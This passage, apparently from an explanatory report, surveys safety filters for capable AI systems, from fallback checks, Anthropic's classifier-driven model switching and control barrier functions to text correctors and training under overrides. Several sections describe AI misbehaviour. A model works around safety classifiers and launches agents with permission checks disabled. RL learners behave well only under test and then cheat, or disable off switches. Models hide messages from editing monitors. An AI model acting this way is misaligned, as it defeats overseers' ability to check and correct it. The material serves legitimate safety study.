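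Goodall instead limits the probability of failure over the whole run. The designer chooses this limit and divides it among the steps, and each proposal must be recoverable with a failure probability below its step's share. For a 5 per cent limit over 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.005 per cent. If the run has no fixed end, the shares must shrink towards zero to keep their sum finite, so the test becomes stricter the longer the system runs.

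It would take about 60,000 simulated recoveries without a failure to establish with 95 per cent confidence that one action meets the 0.005 per cent limit. Goodall's checker avoids running so many simulations by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. The checker calculates a range of likely states at each step of the recovery and tests whether the whole range stays safe. The range is wide in unfamiliar conditions, so the fallback acts more often. More data narrow the range.

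The proof assumes that the system starts in a region where the fallback can keep it, that its dynamics are smooth, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. In simulated control tasks, the method had no safety violations and earned more reward than the alternatives Goodall tested. The fallback and its region came from prior knowledge of each system, so the method doesn't learn safety from scratch.

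### Learning the fallback

RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in October 2026, addresses cases where no fallback exists in advance. It trains one policy for the task and another solely to minimise the chance of ever breaking the safety rule. Ordinary training gives later events less weight, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 500 steps away would count less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one. RECREG therefore trains the fallback with equal weight on every violation, whenever it happens.

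At each step, the task policy's proposal runs if the estimated chance of a later violation, with the fallback in charge afterwards, is below that step's share of the total risk. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the engineers know:

- If they know all the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- If they estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical.
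- If the system learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee is that its estimates eventually converge.

The last option offers the least protection early in training, when both the fallback and the checker may still be wrong. The safety theorem also requires the fallback to meet the overall risk limit from every starting state, which a new fallback may not do. Goodall and Belardinelli found that results on small problems matched their theory. On larger problems, they used DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that plans with a learned world model, and their method had fewer violations than similar approaches. This is weaker than the zero violations in Goodall's tests with a ready-made fallback, though the tasks were different.

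### The F-16 ground-collision system

The automatic system that rescued the student pilot over Arizona applies a recoverability test. The US Air Force began installing it in its F-16s in 2014. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

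The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The computer therefore waits until a pilot who intended to recover would already have acted. This leaves very little margin, so the terrain map and the prediction of the aircraft's path must be accurate.

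According to Air Force figures, accidents in which a working aircraft flew into the ground accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. By 2019, Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving at least seven pilots.

The pilot can override the manoeuvre. This makes sense when the capable policy is a trained person who may know something that isn't on the map, but it would defeat the purpose if the capable policy were an AI system whose judgement was in doubt.

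### Sending flagged requests to a less capable model

The AI company Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for language models. On June 9, 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Opus 4.8 also answered requests flagged as suspected distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to a small number of vetted organisations as Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed.

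Anthropic sent the flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them outright, arguing that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal. For the same reason, the loss from a false alarm in the running example is 0.369 rather than 0.9. Anthropic also wanted to release the new model quickly, before it had made the classifiers precise.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check the user's latest message along with files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so material the user didn't write can trigger a switch. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes two stages. A detector that uses little compute checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model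 then examines those cases, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

A classifier can also fire after the answer has begun. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that the system then keeps the text already written, marks the switch, and has the fallback model continue. The later the classifier fires, the more of the final answer comes from the capable model.

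In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, and the classifiers may then flag it again if it still contains the original request. Staying with Opus avoids repeated switching, but one false alarm can leave a user with the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. In applications that run several agents at once, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to the fallback.

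### False alarms

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The rate was much higher for some kinds of work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which collects results from outside testers, Opus 4.8 took over on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one general set of tests and about 35 per cent in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents.

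The effect was clearest on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, an independent tester, gave Fable 5 a score of 93.2 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but 55.6 per cent when those questions counted as failures. The difference means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the test. These were exam questions, so the classifiers were blocking many harmless science questions, and the fallback recovered most of the loss. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

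Ordinary users also triggered false alarms. Silicon Canals, citing tests by other news outlets, reported that "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms went to Opus 4.8. A disease-modelling researcher said the classifier fired at the start of new coding sessions, including some where the only input was "Hello".

Many of these false alarms resulted from a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When it restored access to the model on July 1, after US export controls forced it to suspend the service, it added a new cybersecurity classifier. It acknowledged that this classifier would flag more harmless requests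 during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what to block, described harmless uses in more detail with help from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could then answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give more help to health professionals. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

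The 85 per cent figure counts all biology fallbacks, so a classifier could also reach it by missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic reports checking that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change. Most of the reduction probably came from harmless questions, since the old classifier blocked almost all biology.

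The cybersecurity classifiers became more selective in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that they blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had, while catching essentially all the harmful examples in its test set. They also began allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. They still blocked the same work on compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers who don't have the source.

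### The current arrangement

The latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, works the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Professionals whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards.

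The fallback models have fallbacks of their own, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains:

| Model | Flagged cybersecurity requests | Flagged biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no switch to another model |

Anthropic therefore trusts a model only for particular subjects. It considers Opus 5 an acceptable fallback for biology because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 of the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. For riskier cybersecurity requests, however, Opus 4.8 replaces Opus 5. Opus 4.8 also has safety systems, and if they block the request, the user gets no answer.

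### Weakening answers without telling the user

Fable 5 launched with a different safeguard for requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording of the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would not see the change. The card listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and adding a small set of retrained weights.

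Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Many argued that a tool should either do what the user asked or make clear that it wouldn't. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

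Anthropic reversed the decision the next day and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic promised flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The article describes the hidden version as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the original card specifically ruled out a switch. By June 11, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 described a visible fallback.

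Hidden weakening has some appeal as a defence, because a visible block shows a malicious user that the system has recognised the request. But hidden weakening also conceals false alarms. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard, the model made a mistake or a classifier wrongly flagged the request, and so can't report the error. Anthropic relies partly on such reports to make its classifiers more precise. A weakened answer may also do harm if someone acts on it believing it is the model's best work. With a visible fallback, the user at least knows which model answered and can judge the answer accordingly.

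### A fallback that is safer because it can do less

The F-16's fallback keeps the aircraft safe by flying it well for a few seconds. Opus 4.8 needs no comparable skill and is a suitable fallback for cybersecurity mainly because it is worse at cyberattacks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently in all its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. The company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

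That conclusion depends on the classifiers, because the model behind them is much more capable. Mythos 5.1, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, succeeded in 245 of 250 test attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 5, which is newer than the cybersecurity fallback, succeeded in 131.

The fallback model may also behave slightly worse than the model it replaces. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on, and found small declines on several measures of behaviour. Some of the conversations had passed to a less well-aligned model, one whose conduct fitted Anthropic's intentions less closely. Anthropic argues that this model is also less able to give dangerous help, and that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help.

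This trade-off is reasonable when the main threat is a user who wants dangerous information. It protects less against a capable model that causes harm on its own initiative, because the classifiers look for particular subjects and an agent can do damage while working on something else. A weaker model that takes over partway through a task may also be left with half-changed files or a process still running. Unlike Goodall's loop, Anthropic's fallback test doesn't check whether the weaker model could recover from such a state.

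The capable policy and the checker are also less separate than in Simplex. The cybersecurity detector reads the capable model's own activations, so a new version of the model could change the signals the detector depends on, and engineers would need to retest the detector. A language-model agent may also be able to act on its safeguards directly, whereas the argument for Simplex depends on the capable policy only being able to make proposals. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

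## Editing and projecting the capable policy's output

A handover discards the capable policy's whole proposal, even when a small change would have made it acceptable. Editing makes the small change instead. In control engineering the usual form is action projection, which replaces a rejected action with the nearest permitted one. If *a* is the proposal and *S* the permitted set, the system carries out

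$$a' = \underset{\hat{a} \in S}{\arg\min}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat{a})$$

A permitted proposal is its own nearest permitted action, so it passes unchanged. The formula requires at least one permitted action and a measure of distance. For numerical commands, engineers usually use straight-line distance. Krasowski and colleagues point out that discrete, unordered actions may have no measure of distance.

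The running example has this problem. Nothing in it settles which action is nearest to the harmful action C, and the answer decides how well the system performs:

| C becomes | A (slow, safe) | B (fast, good) | D (do nothing) | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, because both are fast | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.880 |
| A, because it is the safest way to do the task | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.680 |
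| D, because it has the least effect | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.430 |

With the first rule, editing does better than a correct mask, which earned 0.860. With the third, it does worse than the trusted policy alone.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a rule about where a system may be into a limit on what it may do next. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. The filter then permits only commands that keep *h* from falling too fast. In the simplest version, the condition is

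$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. At the boundary *h* is zero, so the condition doesn't let it fall at all, and the system can't leave.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and its command is its speed. Let *h* be the distance to the wall in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. The filter works as follows:

1. It measures the distance, which is 0.6 metres.
2. It calculates the highest permitted speed, 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 metres per second.
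3. The capable policy proposes 0.8, so the filter changes the command to 0.3.
4. The robot moves, and the filter repeats the calculation with the new distance.

If the capable policy always proposes 0.8, the filter first intervenes 1.6 metres from the wall. The robot then slows down as it approaches and never quite touches the wall. A larger α would let it keep its speed for longer.

Real robots can't change speed instantly, so *h* must also account for braking. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a suitable *h* is hard to find, especially when obstacles move. Once the engineer has one, if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest permitted command is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

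The guarantee assumes that the system starts in the safe region, that the model and measurements are accurate, and that a permitted command always exists. It also assumes that the filter updates the command often enough. If the filter updated only every three seconds, the robot would travel 0.9 metres at its permitted speed of 0.3 metres per second and hit the wall.

### Predictive safety filters

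A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of relying on a barrier function. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version by Wabersich and Zeilinger:

1. The capable policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal. Every predicted state must be safe, and the last must lie in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely.
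3. The system carries out only the first action of the plan, then starts again from the new state.
4. If the search fails, the system continues with the last plan that worked until it reaches the region or a new search succeeds.

The recoverability test used for handovers can only accept or reject a proposal, whereas this search can adjust it. When the car 58 metres from the wall failed the test, the fallback braked at full force. A predictive filter would find that the car needs to brake at only about 0.45 metres per second squared for that second, which leaves it just enough room to stop.

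The guarantee requires the filter to always have the rest of a working plan to fall back on, so the system must start in a state from which a plan exists. The model must also predict the system's movements correctly. If engineers can bound the size of outside disturbances, a robust version of the filter plans for the worst case within those bounds, and other versions allow for measurement errors. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the region where the plan ends may not stay safe. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee in that case.

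### Acting at the limit

When projection changes a command, the result lies on the boundary of the permitted set. In the robot example, proposals of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.3. If the capable policy's proposals were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot would move at 0.3 in 70 per cent of cases.

This leaves no room for error. If the wheels turn too fast and add 0.05 metres per second to every command, the robot moves at 0.35 when the limit is 0.3. It hits the wall after about four seconds. Similarly, if the car's brakes were 2 per cent weaker than the model assumed after that first second of gentle braking, it would hit the wall at nearly 3 metres per second.

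A safety margin fixes this. If the engineer subtracts 0.05 from every limit, the highest permitted speed at 0.6 metres falls to 0.25, and the robot with fast wheels never reaches the wall. But a robot with accurate wheels also slows down and never gets closer than 10 centimetres, so it couldn't plug itself into a charger on the wall. Engineers can measure how large the errors are in practice and reduce the margin to match.

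Projection avoids the main danger of averaging two commands, because its result is always in the permitted set. In the steering example, where every command between −0.2 and +0.2 led to a collision, a proposal of +0.05 becomes +0.2 and the car passes safely. But a proposal of −0.05 becomes −0.2, so the filter has to keep to one side, or a capable policy whose proposals fluctuate around zero could swing the car from side to side.

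The capable policy also keeps much of its influence. If speeds come in steps of 0.01, the robot has 101 possible speeds between 0 and 1, and a limit of 0.3 leaves 31. The capable policy's choice can carry up to 6.7 bits of information per step without the filter and 5 bits with it. The filter prevents a collision, but it does little to stop the policy from signaling through its movements or wasting time.

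### Language-model correctors

A corrector is a model that reads a request and the capable model's draft, then writes the final answer. If π is the capable model and μ the corrector, the probability of answer *y* to request *x* is a sum over all possible drafts *d*:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \sum_d \mu(y \mid d, x)\, \pi(d \mid x)$$

Useful correctors fall somewhere between copying the capable model's drafts and ignoring them. Copying every draft leaves the capable model's output unchanged, while ignoring the drafts produces the corrector's own answers, as in a full handover.

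In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revise them, which gave 50,000 training examples. The correctors first learned to copy answers and then to revise them. Ji and colleagues argue that improving an existing answer takes less ability than writing one, so a small corrector can serve a large model. The corrector also needs no access to the large model's weights.

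They tested the correctors on 11 models. On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved helpfulness by 21.9 per cent and harmlessness by 23.8 per cent on average. But on one of those sets, Llama 2 70B's answers became 6.6 per cent less helpful and only 4.1 per cent more harmless. GPT-4's score for truthfulness also fell by 1.2 per cent.

In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) correct each sentence the capable model writes before it writes the next one. They trained correctors with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on revisions by GPT-4 and two other large models. The smaller corrector improved Llama 2 70B's helpfulness by up to 41.2 per cent and its harmlessness by up to 36.0 per cent. After too many rounds of correction, helpfulness declined because the answers became long-winded.

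The 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy in mathematics by 3.5 per cent, and a 70-billion-parameter corrector did hardly better. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the capable model's ability to use what it already knows once a wrong step has been corrected. But this arrangement also shows the capable model what the corrector changed, and an uncooperative model could use that to learn what the corrector leaves alone.

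Some newer methods act while the capable model is generating text. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) adds a module of 34 million parameters that adjusts the next-token scores of a frozen model with 4.65 billion. The module was trained on 83,400 question-answer pairs to prefer correct answers to the model's own mistakes, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because the module's only input is the capable model's final internal state, it is not an independent check.

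*TRACE* (2026) steers a model from harmful concepts towards benign ones. It changed about 63 per cent of the tokens in harmful responses and about 11 per cent in safe ones. One of its most common changes turned instructions for cyberattacks into a refusal, which is close to replacing the whole response.

### What a weaker editor can notice

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, compared three correctors at IBM. Granite-aligner, IBM's own, first classifies each response as harmful or not, and rewrites only the harmful ones. The other two don't classify responses, so the researchers counted a response as flagged if the corrector changed its wording substantially. The first two columns of percentages show results on BeaverTails, a set of responses that people had labelled as harmful or safe. The last two show the share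 of comparisons in which a panel of reward models preferred the corrected answer to the original.

| Corrector | Parameters | Harmful responses missed | Flagged responses that were safe | Preferred on BeaverTails | Preferred on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-aligner | 7 billion | 1% | 43% | 48% | 17% |
| W2s-aligner | 7 billion | 15% | 21% | 93% | 79% |
| Granite-aligner | 2 billion | 33% | 8% | 99% | 95% |

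Ethical-aligner rewrote almost every response, so it missed almost no harmful ones, but its rewrites of factual answers were usually worse than the originals. Granite-aligner did far less damage, but it missed a third of the harmful responses on one test and between 22 and 23 per cent on two others. Its high win rates probably cover only the responses it corrected. The original answers in those comparisons also came from models without alignment training, which made them easy to improve.

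In the running example, a corrector that missed a third of harmful actions would leave C with a probability of about 0.17, compared with 0.0001 under the trusted policy. The 0.17 figure may be too low for a capable model trying to cause harm, since nobody wrote the BeaverTails responses to fool a corrector. A small model can recognise an insult or a recipe for a poison, but it is much less likely to recognise a subtle security flaw in a program it could not have written. Researchers have nevertheless proposed having a trusted model edit code from an untrusted one. Larger models showed the correctors in *Aligner* and *Stream Aligner* what to correct, but this help may not extend to kinds of harm missing from the training examples.

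An editor can also satisfy a checker without removing the harm. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), GPT-4o edited unsafe responses to make them safe. It often removed dangerous items or made instructions less specific, but in one case it left the content alone and added a note that the scenario was fictional, which is a very small edit by most measures of distance.

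### Damage to good work

A corrector that rewrites a long document can introduce errors in parts that needed no correction. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this by asking models to make a change and then undo it, which would reproduce the original exactly if the model made no errors. One task was to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again.

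The tests covered 19 models and documents from 52 professions. After 20 edits, three of the best models of early 2026 had lost an average of 25 per cent of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50 per cent. GPT-4o, one of the weaker models, lost more than half after only two edits. The errors were few but severe, and a user would not have noticed them without checking the document. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models reproduced without loss.

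These tasks reorganise a whole document, so a corrector that changes one sentence should do less harm. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models lost another 6 percentage points on average, even though such tools can let a model change selected passages without writing out the whole document again.

### Why text has no agreed distance

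Projection works in control because engineers can define both the permitted set and the distance, but neither has an agreed definition for text. Counting changed words or characters is simple but misleading. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding "not", which changes little of a sentence's text but reverses its meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 alters one character and ruins the dish, while changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms alters more characters and leaves the amount the same.

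The recipe example comes from Laban and colleagues, who had to write a separate similarity measure for each of their 52 professions. The general-purpose measures they tried, including another language model's judgement, explained at most 25 per cent of the variation in the scores from their own measures. A designer who wants the smallest acceptable edit would therefore need to know in advance what matters in each kind of document.

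*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) limits the number of edits as a practical substitute. Its guard model hides parts of a prompt in turn to find the words that most make it seem harmful, then replaces them. One rewritten prompt asked for "the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The paper measures success by how often the new prompt counts as safe, which doesn't establish that it still asks for anything the user wanted.

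Text also has no provable permitted set, because a grammar can check a text's form but not its meaning or effects. In practice the check is a classifier, which can be wrong. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no general solution exists. For any language model, they construct a second model and a definition of harm such that all the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's, even one that runs for longer than the model does.

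The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The theorem implies that no efficient filter can be guaranteed to work for every model and every kind of harm. Ordinary harmful text may still be detectable, because the model and the definition of harm in the proof are both artificial.

### Hidden content that survives an edit

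Rewording a text can destroy a message hidden in its choice of words. But Kalai and colleagues, whose consensus-sampling method avoids inspecting outputs, summarise formal results as showing that a model can hide a message so that nobody can remove it without changing the text's meaning, even with unlimited computing power.

The theorem by Perry and colleagues is narrower than that summary. It measures meaning by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. It guarantees that the message almost always survives changes by an editor with realistic computing power, if the edited text stays within a set distance of the original. Embeddings only approximate meaning, so an editor might find a rewording that exceeds this distance but that a reader would still accept.

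Ball and colleagues prove a related result about filters that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can write prompts that still make a specially constructed model produce harmful outputs after the filter has made edits of that class.

Rewording often works against less sophisticated methods of hiding information. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), it almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, but it lowered performance on one of two tests by 8 per cent.

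The more of a draft the corrector preserves, the more the capable model can still influence the result. Suppose a draft contains 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, and 5 places where it recommends one of two options that look equally good to the corrector. These choices can carry 25 bits of information. A corrector that changes the wording but keeps the meaning can remove 20 of those bits. The other 5 are in the recommendations, and the corrector can remove them only by choosing the options itself. This makes the answer worse if the capable model's recommendations were better in ways the corrector couldn't detect.

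## What the capable policy learns when it is trained under the constraint

A KL penalty is part of the training objective, so its effect stays in the finished policy. A checker that masks, replaces or edits actions instead changes the consequences of the policy's choices. A policy trained with a checker adapts to those changed consequences, sometimes in ways its designers don't want.

The robot whose filter limits its speed near a wall could ignore the filter and choose the speeds that would be best without it. It could come to rely on the filter, proposing full speed everywhere because the filter always brakes in time. Or it could learn to avoid overrides, either by slowing down on its own or by driving where the distance sensor doesn't work.

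### Which learners take account of overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Their modified-action version adds a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the system carries out action *a* in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. Without a checker, this is just π(*a* | *s*). With a mask, it is the masked policy. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere, or reads a network's internal activations, before letting it act.

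Many algorithms learn a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the value of the action that the system carried out towards

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where *R* is the reward, γ the discount factor and *s*′ the next state. The algorithms differ in how they choose *a*′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the next state.
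- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the learner's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system carries out next, after any override.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action, so it learns to avoid situations where overrides happen. It may also never converge, because its equations don't always have a solution.

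Evolution strategies, which have no such table, test variants of the whole policy and favour those with the highest reward. They therefore adapt the policy to a checker in whatever way increases reward, including by changing the checker's input.

The convergence proofs require the system to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A perfect shield prevents this for the actions it blocks, so the proofs don't determine how a learner behind it will value those actions.

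### Behaving well only under test

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task whose reward has a flaw. The learner chooses whether to do the task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. When the learner is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner gets a reward of −3.

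Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

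A policy that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well in the test and cheating afterwards. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable, though. In one grid world, a supervisor may stop the learner unless it first disables an off switch. In another, the learner can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite in both.

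Orseau and Armstrong studied the off-switch problem in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility. In their setting, a person interrupts the learner by temporarily imposing a fixed policy, and a safely interruptible learner learns neither to prevent this nor to seek it. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a modified version of Sarsa is too. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to overrides of any kind. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) addresses the further problem that, when there are several learners, each may learn to avoid interruptions by watching what happens to the others.

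### Four ways to record a corrected action

In the whisky task, the designers could make Q-learning avoid the drink by recording the move it proposed instead of the random move actually taken. Q-learning would then treat the randomness as part of the environment. By the same reasoning, recording proposals would give Q-learning an incentive to disable the off switch.

The same choice arises whenever a checker corrects an action during training. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options for what to record: the proposed action with the reward that followed, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from that reward, the executed action, or the last two as separate experiences.

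In the running example, a checker catches every C. The table gives the value a learner would eventually assign to proposing C, depending on what replaces it. B is worth 0.9 in every case.

| Recorded after a rejection | Trusted policy acts instead | C becomes B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.531 | 0.900 |
| Proposed action, penalty of 0.2 | 0.331 | 0.700 |
| Executed action | 1.000 | unchanged |
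| Both of the last two | 0.331 | 0.700 |

Recording the proposed action works well if the trusted policy takes over, because the learner finds that B earns more reward than C. If the checker instead changes C to B, both proposals earn the same reward, and the learner may settle on either unless a penalty breaks the tie.

Recording the executed action gives the worst result here. The trusted policy plays C once in 10,000 times, so the learner eventually finds that C earns 1.0 and proposes it every time. The checker then switches to the trusted policy for every decision, and the system earns only 0.531. If C is replaced with B, C is never played, so a learner that already overestimated C's reward gets no evidence to correct its estimate.

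The tie between B and C does no harm while the checker stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves more generally that a policy trained behind a filter, without taking the filter into account, can in the limit perform as well as one whose training accounts for the safety constraints. The result applies to the policy and filter together, so the policy itself may still always propose C.

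Which action to record also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy, and according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), they must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by something else, so they can use either the proposed action or the executed one.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

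Krasowski and colleagues also tested replacement and projection on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks in which they found masking safe. The tasks were to balance the pendulum and to hold the quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They gave every method the same set of safe states and trained five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and versions of PPO for continuous and discrete actions) with ten random seeds each. Replacement drew a random action from the permitted set.

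Replacement and projection were as safe as masking. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and overrode the policy less often than projection did. For both replacement and projection, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides.

Projection does worse partly because it concentrates experience at the boundary. In the robot example, 70 per cent of training steps could happen exactly at the speed limit, whereas random replacement would spread those steps over the whole safe range. Acting at the boundary also tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost no permitted actions.

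The policy also gets little guidance on how to improve. Proposals of 0.4 and 1.0 earn the same reward once corrected, so nothing pushes the policy from 1.0 towards the safe range. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would fix this, although even a constant penalty helped in these experiments.

How much a policy relies on the checker depends heavily on the combination of algorithm and record. For random replacement on the quadrotor, the checker overrode the following percentages of actions after training:

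| Recorded after a rejection | PPO (continuous) | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 23 | 12 | 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Executed action | 86 | 7 | 5 |
| Both of the last two | 41 | 6 | 5 |

When PPO, which is on-policy, learned from executed actions, the checker was still rejecting most of its proposals at the end of training. For TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy, it mattered much less whether the executed or the proposed action was recorded.

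These results are weak evidence about which method to choose for a larger system. On the pendulum, nearly all the methods ended with similar rewards and no overrides, so the ranking comes mainly from the other task. Even there, it didn't hold for TD3, which earned slightly more with masking than with replacement. Both tasks involve holding a system steady, where a random safe action does little lasting harm, but on an assembly line it could undo half-finished work. In an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues, which Krasowski and colleagues review, a fixed safe action worked better than a random one.

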